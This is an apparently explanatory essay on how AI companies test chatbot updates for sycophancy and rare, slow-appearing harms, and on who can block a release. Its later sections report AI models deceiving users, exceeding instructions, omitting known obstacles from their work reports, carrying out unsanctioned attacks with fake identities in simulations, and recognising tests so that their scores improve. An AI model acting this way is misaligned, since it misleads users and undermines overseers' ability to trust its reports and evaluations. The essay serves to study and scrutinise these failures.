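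| Model | Clears both sides: developer interface | Clears both sides: chat | Accepts framing: developer interface | Accepts framing: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 63% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

DeepSeek cleared both sides four times as often as ChatGPT through the developer interface, but almost equally often in the chat interface. Klem and Peters couldn't determine the cause, though they suspect instructions to sound warm and supportive play a part. The differences may not hold for other kinds of sycophancy. An earlier study they cite found that GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the developer interface than in ChatGPT.

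The gap between interfaces would cancel out in a comparison of the old and new models if it were the same for both. The table gives little reason to expect that, since the gap for moral sycophancy ranges from +24 to −39 points. Companies can avoid this problem more easily than outside researchers can, because they can test both models with the exact instructions and settings users will get.

Longer interactions create another gap in measurement. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) examines the repeated feedback that AI agents receive while they work. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When a simulated user replied "I think you're wrong" and asserted the opposite, average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Merely asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of the answers.

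The size of the effect is uncertain. Jittham reports that models abandoned a correct answer in about 19% of trials and corrected a wrong one in about 6%, which implies that accuracy fell by 13 points rather than six. The models are old and had no tools or long tasks, so the study tested follow-up questions more than agents. Still, accuracy fell for all six models, and a single-question test would have missed the drop. A company that sells a coding agent should measure how often the agent abandons a correct solution after a user objects.

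### Models that pass by disagreeing too much

A model can pass a sycophancy guardrail by becoming stubborn or unpleasant. A model that blames every user gets a perfect score of zero on the paired conflicts, because the test counts only the pairs in which the model clears both sides.

When Cheng and colleagues tried to make models less sycophantic, telling them to be less validating or less indirect removed nearly all reassurance, even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't improve the models' judgement. On general advice questions, GPT-4o's framing score fell to −0.58, which means it accepted the user's framing in only about 2% of cases, compared with 60% for people. Some of these questions, such as how to make friends after having a baby, don't have a premise that needs challenging.

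The same trade-off appears on factual questions. Shapira and colleagues made a test set in which half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a model's mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But when the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted only 27% of them, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. This may be partly because Opus 5 was more confident in its own answers. However, instructing a single model not to be sycophantic had a similar effect, reducing its deference to users and to reliable sources together (a correlation of 0.87 across the newer models).

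A company therefore needs a pair of guardrails, one for accepting unsupported false claims and one for accepting well-supported corrections. With invented figures and a margin of three points on each:

| Model | Accepts unsupported false claims | Accepts well-supported corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20% | 90% | |
| Candidate A | 8% | 55% | Fails |
| Candidate B | 17% | 89% | Passes if the test is precise enough |

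With only the first guardrail, the company would probably choose candidate A, which ignores almost half of the corrections it should accept.

Personal advice needs a similar pair of limits. A company could limit how often the model sides with the person at fault and, separately, how often it blames the person who did nothing wrong. ELEPHANT already contains the data to measure both, because Reddit users had judged that the writers of the original posts in its paired test were not at fault.

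## Can an A/B test detect harm that is rare or slow to appear?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.15% have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people belong to more than one group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presents the figures as an initial analysis that may change materially. OpenAI's detection system has to accept some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and because these signs are rare, a small change in method can change the figures a lot. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

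An A/B test could show whether a new model makes such cases more common. Suppose the rate of heightened attachment is 0.15% with the old model, and the company wants to detect a rise of one tenth, to 0.165%. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645+0.842)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.0015 \times 0.9985 \times 6.18}{0.00015^2} \approx 820{,}000$$

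people, where *p* is the old rate and δ is the rise. (Allowing for the slightly larger variance at the higher rate gives about 860,000.) A non-inferiority test with a margin of 10% also needs about 820,000.

This assumes that the company identifies every case correctly. A classifier might instead catch 90% of real cases and correctly clear 99.9% of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.235% of the control group (0.135% real cases and 0.1% false alarms), so over 40% of the flags would be wrong. A 10% rise in real cases would increase the number of flags by less than 6%, and the test would need about twice as many people to detect the rise.

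| Rise to detect | Classifier | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% from 0.15% | Perfect | 820,000 |
| 10% from 0.15% | Catches 90%, clears 99.9% | 1.6 million |
| 10% from 0.15% | Catches 90%, clears 99% | 7.8 million |
| 10% from 0.07% | Perfect | 1.8 million |

A small test can't reliably detect a small rise in a rare harm. With 10,000 people per group and a perfect classifier, the company would expect 15 cases in the control group and 16 or 17 in the treatment group. It would have about an 8% chance of detecting the rise, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate. It would probably detect a doubling of the rate.

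Finding no cases of a severe harm in a test isn't very reassuring. If none of *n* people are affected, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 people that is 0.03%, or up to 120,000 people on a service with 400 million users.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. Two groups of 1.6 million each would be less than 1% of them, and a 10% rise in heightened attachment across all users would affect about 60,000 more people a week. A company of that size has enough users to run the test and a strong reason to do so.

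Smaller companies can learn more by testing how the model replies in the rare conversations. If the old model replies badly to 20% of emotionally attached users, detecting a rise to 22% takes only about 5,000 conversations per model, which the company can write or collect before release. OpenAI does this with sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. On the set about emotional reliance, its automated graders judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. But clinicians who rated replies to such conversations agreed only 71–77% of the time. These tests also can't show whether the new model draws more people into such conversations.

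### How an average can hide a badly harmed minority

Imagine that a new model raises well-being by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale for 99.85% of users and lowers it by 5 points for the remaining 0.15%. The average change is

$$0.9985 \times 0.02 - 0.0015 \times 5 \approx +0.012$$

so the average improves. It would fall only if the harmed users lost more than 13 points each, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. A guardrail on average well-being would therefore pass this model however badly it treated them.

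Emotional use of ChatGPT is similarly concentrated. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, looking for signs such as affection or requests for support. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in over half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, warns that platform averages may not reveal effects on so small a group.

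Users' preferences can fail to reflect a safeguard's benefit for the same reason. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. A launch rule that required a significant gain in preference would have blocked the safeguard.

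A company can set a separate guardrail for a group it is worried about. Suppose heavy users are 2% of all users but account for half of the cases of heightened attachment. Their rate is then 3.75%, and detecting a 10% rise in that rate takes about 32,000 heavy users in each arm of the test. The test needs fewer people only if the company enrols heavy users specifically. If it enrols people at random and separates out the heavy users afterwards, it needs 1.6 million people per arm to get 32,000 heavy users.

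The company should also define heavy users by their behaviour before the test. If it includes people who become heavy users during the test, and the new model turns some light users into heavy ones, the heavy users in the treatment and control groups are no longer comparable.

A subgroup guardrail protects only groups that someone has thought of. LinkedIn tried to get around this by measuring inequality between users in every experiment, as Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, explain. They use the Atkinson index, which economists developed to compare distributions of income:

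$$A = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{1-\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is user *i*'s value on a metric such as sessions. The company chooses ε, which can't be 1 in this formula, to set how heavily the index penalizes inequality. The index is zero if everyone has the same value.

If ten users each visit once a day, two different features could each double the average to two visits. With one feature, everyone visits twice, and the index stays at zero. With the other, four users average 4.4 visits a day and six average only 0.4. With ε = 0.5, the index is about 0.26, so a manager with this dislike of inequality would give up about 26% of all visits to have the rest spread evenly. An ordinary A/B report would show the same gain for both features.

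LinkedIn applied the method to thousands of experiments and found that changes with no effect on the average often affected some users. One attempt to promote a feature did no harm on average to the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. LinkedIn used the index to choose experiments for review rather than to veto them. Each month, a team picked those with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and discussed them with their owners.

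The method is less suited to a chatbot. In the well-being example, if everyone starts at 7 points and 0.15% of users fall to 2, the index rises by only about 0.0003, so a review of the largest effects would probably miss the harm. And because the index compares whole distributions rather than individuals, it doesn't change if one user falls from 8 to 3 while another rises from 3 to 8.

Using visits as the metric can also make harm look like a benefit. If a flattering model draws lonely people who rarely used the chatbot into using it every day, engagement becomes more equal, and LinkedIn's reviewers would count that as an improvement.

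### Harm that takes weeks to appear

In early 2011, a commercial search engine, almost certainly Bing, deliberately gave worse search results to a random half of the 2.2 million users in an experiment. For 47 days, it ranked their results with an older algorithm (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*). Someone in this group who searched for "yahoo email" got Yahoo's home page first, followed by two largely irrelevant results.

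Sessions per user rose for the first three days. They then declined relative to the control group, but the cumulative fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A team that stopped after three days could have concluded that worse results made people use the search engine more.

Other metrics showed the problem on the first day. Users with the worse results made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group, and their searches succeeded less often. Song and colleagues also examined about 10,000 people who first made one of the badly affected queries after the third week. Among those in the treatment group, daily sessions fell by about 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% at the peak. They also began to use the search engine more for easy tasks, such as finding a well-known website.

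These early signals existed because people can tell when a search has failed, whereas they often don't recognise flattery.

Google studied a slower change, in which people learn to ignore ads after seeing too many bad ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, point out that running an A/B test for longer isn't enough to measure this. Clicks may differ between the groups because the pages differ or because the users have learned to behave differently, and the effect of learning is usually much smaller than the effect of the pages.

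Google separates the two effects with a "post-period". After one group has seen more ads than the other for, say, three months, Google shows both groups the same pages. If the group that saw more ads still clicks less often, the difference must come from what its members learned.

Waiting until the end is slow, so Google also runs a second experiment that picks a new set of people each day to see the extra ads. Each day, it compares them with people who have seen the extra ads all along. Both groups see the same pages that day, so a difference in clicks reflects past exposure, and Google can measure how people learn while the experiment is still running.

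In ten such studies, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The table uses an invented figure of 30 days for people to complete half of the change, to show why short tests miss slow effects.

| Day of measurement | Share of the final effect visible | Users needed, relative to detecting the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 45 times |
| 14 | 28% | 13 times |
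| 30 | 50% | 4 times |
| 90 | 88% | 1.3 times |

At that rate, a seven-day test like Meta's would miss most of the effect. Google found strong long-term effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which benefited both users and the business. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes long-term experiments that LinkedIn has run on ads in its feed.

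An AI company could use a post-period to study dependence. It would give one group a more flattering model for two months, then give both groups the same model and compare how often they ask it to make personal decisions for them. But if the model can still read the flattering conversations through the chatbot's memory, the two groups aren't getting the same treatment. The company would need to clear or switch off the memory in both groups, which users would probably notice.

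### What longer trials of chatbots have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that 981 people completed. The researchers assigned each participant to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

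The March 2025 version reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after controlling for time spent using the chatbot. But people assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Controlling for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. The assigned conditions had no significant effect in the revised results, which *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) also cites.

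People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This finding is correlational, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The same doubt applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with people.

The trial's null result doesn't rule out rare harm. If 0.15% of people are vulnerable, a group of 981 contains one or two of them. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% didn't complete the study, and anyone badly affected may have been among them. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

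Two later trials varied the chatbot's manner more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, at five strengths. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks.

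In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as "wanting" without "liking". Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

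A launch decision based on early ratings or return visits could be wrong. A short test would have overstated how much people enjoyed the relationship-seeking model, and a company running a longer one might have mistaken their growing attachment for success. The rise in sadness came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A company that never withdraws access during testing may not find out how attached its users are until it retires the model.

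In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people.

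As in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the chatbot that did harm scored better on the usual success metrics. But the trial also shows that slow harm isn't necessarily hard to detect. Satisfaction fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and about 390 people per group are enough to detect an average effect of that size with 80% power. The company needs to run the test for weeks and survey users, but it doesn't need millions of them.

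The evidence for this harm is modest. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, and the difference was small. They found no significant effect on how well people felt understood by others. The two trials also had different results on whether the appeal fades, since people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot but decreasingly by the relationship-seeking one. So a company can't count on users to tire of flattery in a longer test.

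UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 new university students in which two weeks of chatting with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting with another student helped. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using the companion chatbot Replika with three weeks of playing word games, then tracked for another four weeks whether people kept using the chatbot or the games. Launch tests could copy this follow-up, since it measures what people do once nobody is asking them to use the product.

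### Holdouts, proxies, monitoring and simulated users

Most of these trials lasted a month or less, and a company that updates its model every few weeks can't wait even that long each time. It can instead keep a small group of users on an old version while everyone else gets the updates. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes such a holdout group at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests a day. People in the group see none of the changes, so the company can measure the combined long-term effect of the changes. Collis used a Facebook holdout to study the effects of ads over nine years.

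Holdouts are particularly good at catching small harms that add up. Suppose ten updates each raise the rate of heightened attachment by 1%, for a combined rise of about 10%. Detecting just one of the 1% rises would take about 82 million people per group, even with a perfect classifier. A holdout can detect the combined rise with far fewer. Because its comparison group is everybody else, it needs only about half as many people as each group in an evenly split test. With the 99.9% classifier, that is about 800,000 people, or 0.2% of 400 million.

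But nearly everyone has been exposed to the harm by the time a holdout reveals it. People in the holdout also miss safety improvements. OpenAI says that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, and it would be hard to justify keeping hundreds of thousands of people on the previous model just to measure that benefit.

Short-term proxies can help predict slow harm before launch. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that an ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to predict whether people will learn to ignore ads. Google built these measures into how it evaluates changes. Song and colleagues predicted whether a frequent user would search more or less the following week with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Clicks and session length were among the best predictors, while the number of sessions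 was of little use.

A sycophancy score could be a proxy for the harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but someone would first have to show that models with higher scores do more harm over time. Each data point would require a trial lasting weeks or months. Google had the same difficulty. Its studies took about three months each, and it found that its models couldn't easily predict the effects of changes to the page design. A proxy could also stop working once a company trains its models to score well on it, as happened to Meta's reward model with V12.

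Monitoring after launch covers every user, including those no trial would recruit. It is also the only one of these methods likely to find the rarest cases. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot conversations left people very confident in outlandish beliefs, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Such reports can prompt an investigation, but they don't give a rate or show which model version was responsible. Comparing rates before and after a launch is also unreliable, because the users, the season and the classifier may all have changed.

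Simulated users let a company look for harm without exposing anyone to it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a perfectly rational user. In an invented example of the basic idea, a user thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbours are spying on her. She assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to produce supporting evidence if they are spying as if they aren't, but it supports her either way. After five supportive replies, she reasons correctly from this false assumption and raises her odds that they are spying from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%.

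A simulation like this can show how harm could happen and which replies make it worse, but not how many people will be harmed, because that depends on how real people think, when they stop chatting and whether a friend intervenes. Simulated users are therefore useful for rejecting a bad model early, but a model that passes still needs testing with people.

### Is it ethical to measure a suspected harm?

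Phang and colleagues believe that platforms should tell users about any experiment relating to emotional well-being and include only those who opt in. Kirk and colleagues followed that principle. They obtained informed consent and approval from an ethics board, and they continuously monitored participants' welfare. Ordinary A/B tests have much weaker protections, and most users never know they are in one.

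Applying the principle to every A/B test would be strange, however, because a company could release an update to 400 million people without asking them but would need consent to check on a small sample whether the update harms them. Suppose the update raises the rate of heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.165%. A treatment group of 1.6 million would have about 240 extra cases a week, compared with about 60,000 if the company released the update to everyone untested.

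Adding a guardrail to a test the company would run anyway doesn't expose anyone to additional risk, and it makes the company more likely to stop. But searching conversations for signs of mania intrudes on users' privacy. Phang and colleagues limited the intrusion by having software classify the conversations without human review and storing only the resulting categories.

Deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm is different. The 2011 search experiment wasted some of its participants' time and tried their patience, but a model that the company expects to encourage delusions could harm someone far more seriously. If offline evaluations already show that a model does this, the company should fix it rather than run an A/B test to measure how many people it harms. If researchers still need to know how harmful a behaviour is, they should ask for consent, screen out people at high risk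 and set rules in advance for stopping. With these safeguards, however, the results may not apply to the people most likely to be harmed. The OpenAI–MIT studies, for instance, excluded people who said they were under 18.

When its classifier flags someone who may be suicidal, the company must also offer help rather than only record the case. It should offer the same help in both groups, even if this makes the difference between the models harder to detect.

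If a company suspects that a model already in use is causing harm, it can test a version that reduces the suspected cause. To test for harm from sycophancy, for example, it can give the treatment group a less sycophantic version and leave the control group on the current one. This measures the same difference as a test that adds sycophancy, but nobody gets a model that the company believes is worse than the one they had. If the less sycophantic version proves better, the company can end the test and give it to everyone.

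## Who can block a release when metrics and judgement disagree?

Suppose a company will accept a rise of up to two percentage points in its models' sycophancy rate. A new model's estimated rise is 1.4 points, but the upper confidence limit is 2.3, so the model fails. An engineer then finds that the AI judge mislabelled the replies to some prompts. Without those prompts, the upper limit is 1.9 and the new model passes.

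The engineer probably looked for errors only because the model had failed, so even if removing the prompts is correct, somebody has to decide which result counts. A guardrail therefore needs an owner as well as a threshold. If the owner's bonus depends on launching the update, the guardrail won't offer much protection. LinkedIn put the people responsible for page speed in charge of the limit on it, and Airbnb sends breaches to a group of stakeholders.

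The owner also needs the authority to block a release. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and disliked HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, before its release. The company launched it despite the team's objection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company chose performance metrics over "vibes".

It still isn't clear who made that decision. OpenAI wrote, "we decided to launch the model". In a July 2025 Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technology officials asked who was accountable for authorising the release and what score the model had to reach.

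### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

After the rollback of HH, OpenAI said its safety review would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to add sycophancy evaluations to the process.

It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A ...". This is the most important part of the promise because it covers what happened with HH. Under the new policy, an update that users liked could be stopped because a few experts sensed something was wrong with it.

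But the policy doesn't name the person or team that approves a model's behaviour. It also doesn't specify how many experts must object, how serious the objection must be, or who decides if the head of ChatGPT disagrees with them. A company could listen to its experts, overrule them every time, and still comply with the policy.

Georgetown Law's brief adds that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes by July 2025 and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The public can still check parts of the promise against what OpenAI has published and done since.

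| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published offline and live-traffic results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Block launches over behaviour | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
| Explain the limitations of smaller updates | OpenAI published a safety card for an October 2026 update |
| Block on qualitative signals when A/B results are good | GPT-6.1 Astra isn't a clear example, because it did badly on formal tests |

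The third row describes a real change. In 2025, OpenAI described its safety testing in public system cards only for big launches, and it released HH without an announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card for an update to two existing models, with sections on hallucinations, mental health, deception and performance in cases that users had flagged.

The GPT-5 card reported a sycophancy score, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section under that name in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally or report it under another heading. Even so, readers can't easily compare the two models on sycophancy, and a guardrail is much harder to check from outside if its results aren't published in the same form each time.

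In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to question unfounded claims without becoming cold, and that the company says this work isn't finished. Its figures are for GPT-5, which was by then more than a year old. They are good evidence that OpenAI reduced sycophancy after HH, but they can't show whether OpenAI blocked, or would have blocked, a later model's release for sycophancy. In Klem and Peters' spring 2026 tests, ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides in 45% of conflicts, which suggests that the problem hadn't gone away.

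### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks the model carries out without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

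Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls this combination potentially dangerous. If an agent deletes files without permission and admits it, the user can at least try to restore them, but if it hides the deletion, she may not find out until she needs the files.

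The decision hurt OpenAI, which announced it the day before DevDay, its developer event. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as an attempt to make the model sound powerful, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety. I think the simpler explanation, that the test results worried OpenAI, is more likely.

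So OpenAI can block a model over its behaviour. But the decision doesn't test the hardest part of the 2025 promise, because the safety staff's judgement apparently matched the formal evaluations. HH, by contrast, had good evaluation scores and A/B results, and only the experts' impressions counted against it.

The harms also differ in how customers respond to them. People who pay for an agent generally don't want it to lie to them or open apps without permission, so preventing those harms is partly in the company's commercial interest. But users often like sycophancy, at least in the short run, so a company that withholds a deceptive agent might still release a sycophantic chatbot.

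### Why Grok 4.1 went ahead

xAI's release of Grok 4.1 in November 2025 is closer to the HH case. Users preferred the new model in blind tests on live traffic, while its measured sycophancy rose from 7% to 19% or 23%, depending on the mode.

| | Grok 4.1 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of release | Won 64.78% of blind comparisons | Expected to be much better at working without human help |
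| Against release | Sycophancy up by 12 or 16 points | More deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions |
| Would users object? | Often not | Usually, if they found out |
| Decision | Released | Withheld |

OpenAI had no sycophancy test for HH, but xAI had one for Grok 4.1. Both modes would have failed even a guardrail with a generous margin of ten points. Either no such guardrail applied, or somebody who could enforce it thought the rise in sycophancy was acceptable. The preference tests couldn't show whether it was acceptable, because users may have preferred Grok 4.1 partly for agreeing with them more, but may equally have preferred it for better writing or more useful answers.

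xAI's model scored 23% on a test built to provoke sycophancy, up from 7% for the previous model. The rate in ordinary conversations may be much lower. To use that as a defense, xAI would need to show that the rise disappears in real traffic, which it can't do with a preference score.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 50 days after announcing that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It had said that it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. It kept releasing other models in the meantime. In late October, it published a safety card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

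The September card for GPT-6 Astra lists two tests under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users", one on coding and one on a broken search tool. The October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna adds a section called "Blocker Deception", which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The name suggests that it tests whether a model admits that something prevented it from finishing a task. For example, an agent might be unable to run half of a program's tests but report that the program works.

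In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Since GPT-6.1 Astra had been more deceptive than earlier models, this suggests that OpenAI fixed much of the problem. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld one model partly over its honesty, then released another that had also become less honest in one respect.

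These decisions may be consistent, because the second regression could be much smaller than the first and well within a margin OpenAI had set beforehand. Without knowing the margin, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is also less reassuring than it sounds. On the day OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the current one protects users only if the current one is good enough. OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025,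 when it replaced HH with an earlier model that Altman also considered too sycophantic.

Mowshowitz argues that similar scores actually mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. An invented example shows how that could distort a score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 5%. If its successor misbehaves in 20% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is

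$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.80) = 4\%$$

The score has improved although the behaviour is twice as bad. Nobody knows whether GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are off by a similar amount. A company can't find out by running more of the same tests, so someone has to judge how far to trust the scores.

Not every threshold at OpenAI works as a veto, either. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same level and was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for the ability to improve AI systems. Crossing such a threshold changes the conditions of release. That makes sense for a capability that also has good uses, but it's harder to think of good uses for a tendency to deceive people.

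### How commercial pressure affects the decision

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use, among other things. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time because some colleagues asked why it should matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure.

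Turley's "Code Orange" message of October 2025 described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. The memo linked to it set the goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Suppose a safer update would cost 0.5% of daily users. Everything else the company does would then have to raise daily use by

$$\frac{1.05}{0.995} - 1 \approx 5.5\%$$

instead of 5%. Whoever insists on the safer update makes every other team's job about a tenth harder, and everyone can see who is responsible. If the update prevents some people from becoming dependent on the chatbot, nothing in a daily-user target rewards that. In fact, it may count against the update, since dependent people come back every day.

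A growth target doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI overruled a safety concern to meet it. Most companies want more users, and OpenAI could raise daily use by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement" and defends return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

This reply reasonably describes why people use ChatGPT in general. But flattery can bring people back too, so a rise in daily use can't settle a dispute between a product team that thinks an update is useful and experts who think it is flattering.

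Commercial pressure also pushes in the other direction. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and HH had been an embarrassment. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises Astra for professional work, and a business that catches an agent lying may cancel its contract. These pressures are strongest when people can see the harm and trace it to the product, and with sycophancy they often can do neither.

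Competition makes it harder for one company to delay a release. Jackson worries that Anthropic might take advantage of a delay at OpenAI, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to push past safety concerns because they are behind. If rivals release their models anyway, some of OpenAI's users will move to a model that may be no safer. That weakens the argument for withholding a slightly worse model, though a company that wants to launch has a motive to accept this reasoning.

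### Can anyone outside the company block a release?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to decide. He argues that governments need the power to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because without that oversight companies have every reason to behave recklessly. He also thinks OpenAI is harder to trust because it has failed to secure its models and been slow to disclose incidents.

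US officials have so far relied on requests and voluntary commitments. In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic outputs and asked them, among other things, to keep decisions about model safety separate from revenue optimisation. If OpenAI did this for ordinary updates as well as new models, the head of ChatGPT couldn't overrule the safety staff to meet a growth target. The letter can't block a release, however, and its main effect may come later, if prosecutors use subpoenas, such as those OpenAI received in June 2026, to find out who ignored a warning.

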